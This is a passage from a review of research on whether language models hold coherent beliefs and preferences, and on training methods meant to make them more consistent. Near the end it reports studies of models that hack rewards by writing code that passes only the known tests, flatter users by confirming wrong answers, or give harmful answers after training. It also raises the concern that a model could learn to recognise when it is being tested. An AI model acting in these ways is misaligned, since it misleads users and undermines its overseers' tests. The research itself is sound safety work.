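| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 1.61 | 0.595 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 12.00 | 0.681 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 10.31 | 0.688 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 8.03 | 0.739 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 14.77 | 0.743 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. Size is not the only influence, since the Llama model with 1.24 billion weights scored higher than a larger GPT-2 model and almost as high as a Pythia model nearly ten times its size. The coefficient also rose with scores on four of six capability benchmarks. In saved copies of four Pythia models from different points in their training, it rose slightly with longer training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

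Because the coefficient is a correlation, it does not measure the size of the shifts. A model whose shifts were always half as large as they should be would have a coefficient of 1, although it would break Bayes' rule at every update that called for a change. All the models shifted too little, and for those in the table the observed shifts grew only 0.29 to 0.48 times as fast as the expected ones. At 0.48, a model that should move from 0.50 to 0.88 would move only to about 0.72.

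Measuring the average error would catch this but would miss other failures. If a model gave every possible word the same probability, its expected and observed shifts would both be zero, and so would its error. The researchers suspect that the use of an error measure also explains why an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, since such measures can penalise more confident models.

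Another reason not to expect a score of 1 is that the likelihood and the posterior come from different texts. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author before the evidence, and the posterior from a text that puts the evidence first. Even a perfect predictor of text could therefore produce probabilities that do not satisfy Bayes' rule.

### Whether beliefs survive other beliefs

A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measures this fragility by checking a belief P against each other statement x that the model does not reject:

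stability of P = share of statements x for which p(P given x) is above t

The threshold t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements the model believes. The researchers obtained the probabilities from a probe that classified statements as true, false or neither, and they estimated p(P given x) from sentences of the form "Given x, P". If there are 1,000 other statements that a model does not reject, and the probability of P stays above the threshold given 880 of them, the stability of P is 0.88. The typical average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words.

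The study covered 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights and found no consistent relationship between the stability of a model's beliefs and its size or number of layers. Some of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about cities and medicines than larger models from the same family, but this pattern did not hold in other families and was largely absent for word meanings. Instruction tuning was associated with greater stability in 28 of 36 comparisons.

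The models are hard to compare because their thresholds differed. For medicines the threshold was 0.36 for Mistral 7B and 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B, so a belief had to fall to a lower probability in the smaller model before it counted as unstable. Stability is also different from coherence, because a coherent model should give up P if x is strong evidence against it. The researchers tested coherence separately, but only on one pair of statements at a time, which would not reveal a circle like the one with Ana, Ben and Cleo.

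They also tested how models responded when a user repeatedly challenged a belief. Among beliefs that a model held with similar strength, the less stable ones moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. Model size may matter more for this kind of pressure. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* reports that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to be less swayed by a belief expressed in their context, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models showed no such trend.

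### Preferences on a ladder

Preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way to beliefs. Anyone who prefers a good generator to a holiday should also prefer an excellent generator to the same holiday. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this idea to test an earlier claim that language models develop more coherent values as they get larger.

They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. Models made each comparison 20 times, ten times in each order. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of choices that went to the seven versions, a coherent model should satisfy

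p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

against every other outcome. One model's results therefore contain 3,000 such sequences, and a single dip, such as from 0.50 to 0.48, makes a sequence fail. The table gives the percentage that passed for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
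| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Coherence did not consistently increase with size. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 mini did better than both the smaller and the larger version, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 also scored below two much less capable models, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0 per cent) and Ministral 3B (58.2 per cent). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model's values more coherent, but they did not test this.

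When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose between two versions from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 91 to 99 per cent of the time, so the failures do not come from an inability to tell which version is better.

A model can pass without having coherent preferences, though. If it always chose the option labelled "A", each version would win exactly half the time, and the flat sequence would count as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had fairly flat results on average, which may explain part of its score, the highest in the table. A separate test found an overall trend across the seven versions in 58 to 64 per cent of its sequences, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning, which had the lowest score. By this test, GPT-5.4 nano responded more reliably to improvements in the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which might have favoured it.

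### Reasoning compared with size

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made more difference than size. It raised the score of nano, the smallest model, by 33 points, mini's by 20 and the largest model's by 17, and nano with reasoning did better than the largest model without it. Some of this gain may not be real, because reasoning also made sequences with an overall trend less common at all three sizes. In nano, their share fell from 86 to 77 per cent. Outside this family, reasoning helped two models slightly and made GLM-4.5 worse. On the reworded logic questions of CRTBench, high reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4-mini but not GPT-5.4.

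Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of inconsistency by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into a systematic part (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance):

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that makes the same mistake every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, error-incoherence fell as size increased on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, although this trend was noisy.

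Variance can fall as models get larger even while its share of the error rises. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.04 for each. Error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent, while variance falls by more than half. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors overall. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

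In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models made less consistent errors on questions where they reasoned for longer, probably in part because those questions were harder. But among attempts at the same question, the longer half also had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy. Allowing more reasoning, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. One possible explanation is that an unusually long attempt is often a sign that the model has gone wrong, while a larger reasoning allowance lets it correct mistakes.

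Averaging several answers also helps with this kind of inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. But if a model consistently gives one answer to a question and a different answer to its paraphrase, averaging repeated answers to each will not make them agree.

### Why the studies disagree

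The studies tested different models and asked for different things:

| Study | Models | Effect of size or capability |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra | More coherent with capability |
| *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* | GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, up to about 15B | More coherent with size |
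| *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* | Gemma (7B, 9B, 27B), Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B), Mistral (7B, 12B, 24B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 72B) | No consistent trend |
| Ajayi and colleagues | GPT-5.4 (three sizes), Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-4.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Mistral Small, Ministral 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Uneven |
| Hägele and colleagues | Qwen3 up to 32B for size; also Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini | Depends on the difficulty of the question |

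The two studies with a clear upward trend used lenient measures. Smolin and Wilder's main results require only that decisions become more likely as the belief gets stronger, and the Bayesian coefficient requires only that shifts be roughly proportional to the correct ones. The ladder test, by contrast, allows no reversals. A more lenient measure is how close each sequence comes to the nearest steadily ordered one. On that measure, even GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning scored 0.85 out of 1, and the average was 0.93. Coherence on strict measures of credences does not simply rise with capability either. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest arbitrage profit of 15 models, which included the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

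The source of the evidence also matters. Smolin and Wilder gave their models the same facts about a patient in every conversation, while the stability study relied on what models had stored about cities, medicines and words. A more capable model should be better at interpreting evidence it has just been given, but this need not make its stored beliefs agree. The stability study also put both statements into a single text and used a probe to measure the result, so it did not compare answers across conversations.

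Size is also a poor proxy for capability. Developers have improved small models so much that a recent one can outperform an older model many times larger. Size is therefore most informative when comparing models within one family, although developers may have trained those models differently too.

Potash's tests covered newer models than any of these studies. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which fits the idea that more capable models are more coherent. But the problems had correct answers that a model could calculate, so greater accuracy alone would have produced much the same result. A fairer comparison would give stronger models harder questions, so that every model had the same accuracy, and then check whether the stronger models' wrong answers were more consistent with one another.

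## Training models to be coherent

Larger models are not reliably more coherent, and training on correct answers does not reliably help either. One likely reason, as in the example of the two authors, is that ordinary training scores each answer separately, so a contradiction between two answers adds no penalty.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a term that scores the answers to several related questions together. Let y₁ to yₙ be the answers that a model gives, in separate contexts, to the questions x₁ to xₙ. A consistency function φ is 0 if these answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

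ordinary score + λ × average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Suppose a model affirms each of the three statements about Ana, Ben and Cleo with probability 0.9. In separate conversations it will affirm all three about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so the average of φ is about −0.73. Training can raise this average by making the model less likely to affirm at least one of the statements, even if nobody knows who is tallest.

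The function φ can express many requirements, such as that paraphrases get the same answer or that a user's opinion doesn't change the model's answer to a factual question. Pres and colleagues suggest using a language model to calculate φ, since recognising a contradiction is easier than avoiding one. The formula must also keep the ordinary score, because otherwise a model could avoid contradictions by saying nothing useful.

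### Repairing answers outside the model

Early systems corrected a model's answers without changing its weights. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants in a separate memory, along with its confidence in each. It also used 2,612 supplied rules, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A program called a constraint solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Changing an answer added a larger penalty the more confident the model was in it, and breaking a rule also added a penalty.

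Suppose the model answers that a swallow is a bird, with a confidence of 0.9, and that it is a fish, with a confidence of 0.6. These answers break the rule that a bird is not a fish. If breaking the rule carries a penalty of 1, and changing an answer carries a penalty equal to its confidence, the system minimizes the penalty by rejecting the answer that a swallow is a fish. Adding stored answers to the prompt also helps with later questions. The model wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but got this right when the prompt included the fact that swallows are not fish. The system's answers became more consistent and more accurate.

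In a later version, described in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), the model generated the rules itself by explaining why each possible answer might be true. One model had rated as true the claims that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do. Its explanations supported the first claim and conflicted with the second, so the solver rejected the second. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, and overall accuracy did not fall.

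These models would still give the old contradictions if asked directly. Forcing answers to agree can also make them less accurate. When Dragonevskiy moved the credences of a small untrained model to the nearest coherent values, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on statements asked in two formats. For example, if the model gives a true statement a credence of 0.55 in one format and 0.35 in the other, only the first answer is correct, because it is above 0.5. Moving both credences to 0.45 reduces the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605, as expected from Joyce's proof, but makes both answers wrong.

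### Deductive closure training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had a model work out consequences in context, then trained it on the results. Suppose the model has written the seed sentence "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor". The method continues as follows:

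1. The model writes statements that follow from the seed, such as "Japan had no emperor after Meiji", and statements that contradict it, such as "Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan".
2. The model gives each statement a probability of being true. Suppose these are 0.6 for the seed, 0.2 for the implication and 0.9 for the contradiction.
3. A program finds the most probable consistent set of labels.
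4. Fine-tuning uses the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it can also use the false ones, as examples of claims to which the right answer is "False".

In step 3, the program chooses the labels t₁, t₂ and so on that maximise

p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ), among consistent labels only

If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.012. If the seed is false, the other two can take their more probable labels, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.288. The program therefore labels the seed false, although the model assigned it a 0.6 probability of being true. When the seed comes from a trusted source or states a new fact, the researchers fix its label as true, and the program only discards statements that conflict with it.

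Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. Without any labelled data, it raised accuracy on a set of true and false claims from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent, or to 77.5 per cent when they skipped step 3. They also tested it on pairs of incompatible claims, for example that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The method reduced the share of pairs in which the model classified both claims as true from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent. Training only on seeds that the model rated as probable reduced this share to 20.4 per cent, so the implications and contradictions contributed little to the improvement.

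Training on the consequences that a model writes down helped more with new facts. After ten edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the model answered 30.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 0.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.1 per cent with the editing method MEMIT. After 1,000 edits, the figures were 15.4, 4.1 and 0.6 per cent respectively. The method also weakened the reversal curse, since the consequences can include the reverse of a fact. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 2.2 to 48.3 per cent for parents and children, but reached only 10.7 and 15.7 per cent in two tests with names and descriptions. The researchers did not generate further consequences from the first set.

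### Training against a bettor

Deductive closure training supplies more consistent examples but still scores them one at a time. In September 2026, Dragonevskiy changed the score itself by adding a penalty equal to a bettor's guaranteed profit. For a statement and its negation, and for a statement asked in two formats, the penalties are

negation penalty = |p(statement) + p(negation) − 1| / 2

format penalty = |p(statement in format 1) − p(statement in format 2)| / 2

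These are the arbitrage profits for each pair. Credences of 0.8 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation cost the model 0.2.

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer factual questions, with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the typical profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the answers. But in two of the four runs, the model achieved this with credences that no longer tracked the truth. Dragonevskiy found that when this happened, the model either gave every statement a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts. Joyce's proof shows that more accurate coherent credences exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

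A second experiment added a calibration term, (p − t)², where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Under this term, a credence of 0.5 always receives a penalty of 0.25, while the penalty is only 0.01 for a credence of 0.9 in a true statement and 1 for complete confidence in a false one. Both forms of collapse therefore received large penalties. Dragonevskiy left out statements about invented things, for which 0.5 can be an appropriate credence. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind of training.

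| Measure | Before training | Answers only | With bettor and calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts (%) | 55.3 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons (%) | 73.0 | 94.0 | 91.4 |

Eight of the ten runs with the bettor met the criteria for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed them. The calibration term alone cut the profit from negations from 0.282 to 0.118, so the bettor was not responsible for all of the improvement. But the calibration term did not improve agreement across formats, so the gain there must have come from the bettor.

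In these experiments the researcher told the bettor which statements were related, but this would be impossible for ordinary text. Dragonevskiy therefore replaced the bettor with a small network that had to choose among four real pairs and four false ones, such as a statement and the negation of an unrelated statement. The network saw only the credences and surface features of the sentences. It learned to place 75 per cent of its bets on real pairs, up from about half, and the model it trained became about as coherent as in the earlier experiments.

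Results were less stable for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs collapsed to 51 per cent accuracy on facts. None of four later runs with adjusted settings collapsed, but four runs are too few to show that the new settings prevent the problem.

Low profits are also harder to interpret at this size, because the larger model was almost certain about nearly every statement, one way or the other, even before this training. At the tenth percentile, its confidence was still equivalent to a credence of about 95 per cent or more. A model that answers 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation is perfectly coherent whether or not it has any grounds for certainty, so some of the coherence that seemed to come with size was overconfidence. The problem doesn't affect every model. SmolLM3, which is from another family, was much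 less confident about invented things than about real ones.

### Matching self-descriptions to behaviour

The same idea can make a model's description of itself agree with what it does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model in one context how it behaves and observed its behaviour in another. They then used reinforcement learning to make the two agree, by changing the description, the behaviour or both.

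In one experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins. It was given the true biases of 50 of them, but only sequences of heads and tails for the other 50. At first, it could produce sequences with the right bias for these other coins but could not state the bias. Pres and colleagues then trained it on 40 of them, rewarding it for stating biases that made its own sequences probable. For the remaining ten, its stated biases explained 24 per cent of the variation in its behaviour before this training and 64 per cent after. A model given the true biases of the 40 coins reached 62 per cent.

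In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B described which requests it would refuse. Gemini then wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to its description. The model refused 36 per cent of them before training and 92 per cent after training that changed its descriptions. When training changed the model's behaviour instead, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers fell from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

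Here too, the easiest way to be consistent was to be uninformative. Models tended to settle on principles such as "be safe", which their actions would rarely clearly violate. To counter this, Pres and colleagues prompted the models for specific rules and had several judges interpret the rules according to different ethical theories, since the judges would disagree about a vague rule.

### Learning from a Bayesian

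Better training targets can also make a model's updates more coherent, even without a loss term that compares contexts. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, and reveals their choice after each round. An ideal assistant starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

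The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the flights that users actually chose and the other on the ideal assistant's recommendations. The version trained on the recommendations made the ideal recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on users' choices and 33 per cent for guessing. Users' choices depend partly on preferences they have not yet revealed, whereas the assistant's recommendations show what to conclude from the evidence so far.

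A probe could also read the assistant's beliefs about the user more accurately from the second model's activations. When Tsvilodub and colleagues altered these activations to represent different preferences, the second model's recommendations mostly changed to match, while the first model's barely did. They then calculated the best recommendation given the beliefs the probe found. For the second model, this matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 86 per cent of the time, only two percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the first model, the gap was nine points. The second model's remaining errors therefore seem to come mostly from inaccurate beliefs, not from failing to act on them.

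The study covered only one task, in which the prompt contained all the evidence about a user. It shows that a model can learn to update its beliefs well within one conversation, but not that those beliefs will agree across conversations.

### Whether gains carry over to other relations

Pres and colleagues hope that training models on some kinds of consistency will improve other kinds too, just as instruction tuning helps models follow kinds of instructions that were not in their training data. The evidence so far supports a more limited effect.

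Dragonevskiy trained models only on pairs of statements but also tested triples of comparisons, like those between Ana, Ben and Cleo. Training with the bettor and calibration term reduced the profit from these triples from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on answers alone raised it to 0.020. However, the training pairs used the same relations, such as "higher than", so the improvement may have spread to other questions about those relations rather than to a new rule of logic. In the first experiment, the improvement did not extend to conjunctions, such as "A and B", where the profit was 0.070 before training and 0.069 afterwards.

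Training carried over better to a new way of expressing negation. Dragonevskiy took a version of Phi-3.5 trained on sentences containing the Russian for "it is not the case that" and tested it with "it is false that". The bettor's profit was almost zero with the familiar phrase and 0.005 with the new one, compared with 0.126 on the new phrase for a model trained without the bettor. All these sentences came from templates, and nobody has tested the method on ordinary text.

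Self-CTRL also improved agreement between descriptions and behaviour for two categories of request left out of training. Both categories still consisted of requests that a model might refuse, and Pres and colleagues do not claim that the method would make a model consistent in every field.

### Coherent but wrong

Someone who believed the earth is flat, and whose other beliefs were all consistent with that, would lose nothing to Dragonevskiy's bettor. So training for coherence alone can help a model only if its beliefs already favor the truth to some degree.

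Akyürek and colleagues worked out when a simplified version of their method makes a model more accurate. The answers that the model generates to related questions must be correct with probability at least p*, and including a correct one in the prompt must multiply the chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p* on average. For example, if p* is 0.8 and the model alone is right half the time, adding a correct related answer must raise this to at least 62.5 per cent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that models can improve themselves in this way when the pre-trained model approximates the process that produced the data well.

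Consistency training can strengthen a model's bad habits if they are more stable than its good ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four flaws each. They then applied seven consistency training methods across 602 runs. Five of the methods have a model produce answers, select, revise or score them, and train on the results. The other two teach it to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each flaw became less common.

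| Flaw | Example | Runs with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice | 72 |
| Reward hacking | Writing a program that passes only the known tests | 63 |
| Spurious correlations | Rating a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance | 50 |
| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum | 25 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a simple, stable strategy, whereas models hack rewards in many different ways. In line with this, answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

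They also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a flaw worse exactly when flawed answers tend to score higher. For example, if 30 per cent of answers are sycophantic and these always score above the rest, the highest-scoring of three answers is sycophantic 66 per cent of the time. In the experiments, though, scores usually had little to do with whether an answer was flawed, so this effect cannot explain most of the results.

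In a control experiment, the researchers retrained models on one of their own ordinary answers to each prompt, without checking for consistency. This reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency training may therefore come from retraining alone. The control did not increase sycophancy, whereas having models revise their answers raised it by 7.8 percentage points.

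These models were already sycophantic, so their own answers were a poor standard to train on. An ordinary chatbot gives fewer sycophantic answers when the prompt contains no misleading cue, so consistency training can reinforce good behaviour. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pre-trained Llama 3.1 models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned ones.

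Pres and colleagues raise the more speculative concern that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere could lead a model to represent itself as a single agent, which might help a badly behaved model recognise when people are testing it. But they also argue that a model that describes its own behaviour accurately would be easier to supervise.

Another study from June 2026, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), shows how useful coherence can be when a model already contains the right information. The researchers wanted models to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party. Models do this better when the prompt includes examples of the group's answers. The researchers had a program search for the set of answers that best predicted each other according to the model, instead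 of collecting real answers. They did not change the model's weights.

With Llama 3.1 70B, these examples worked about as well as examples labelled by people. On a survey of many countries, accuracy was 71.7 per cent with the model's own labels and 71.2 per cent with human labels. On a survey of American political groups, it was 81.9 and 81.0 per cent. Mahbub and colleagues also built sets of examples that had just as many correct answers but were less coherent. Accuracy with these was about eight points lower on both surveys, so the benefit of coherence was not just a matter of having more correct labels.

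This does not contradict Africa and Mani. The correct answer in these surveys is what most members of a group believe, which a large model can learn from their writing, and a coherent set of answers helps it identify the group. The same method could train a model to accurately imitate people who think the earth is flat. Its success also depends on how much the model has already learned. The examples made OLMo 3 7B worse on three of four tests, and even the large Llama model did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia. For groups that the model had learned little about, human answers to the questions where its predictions were least certain helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.
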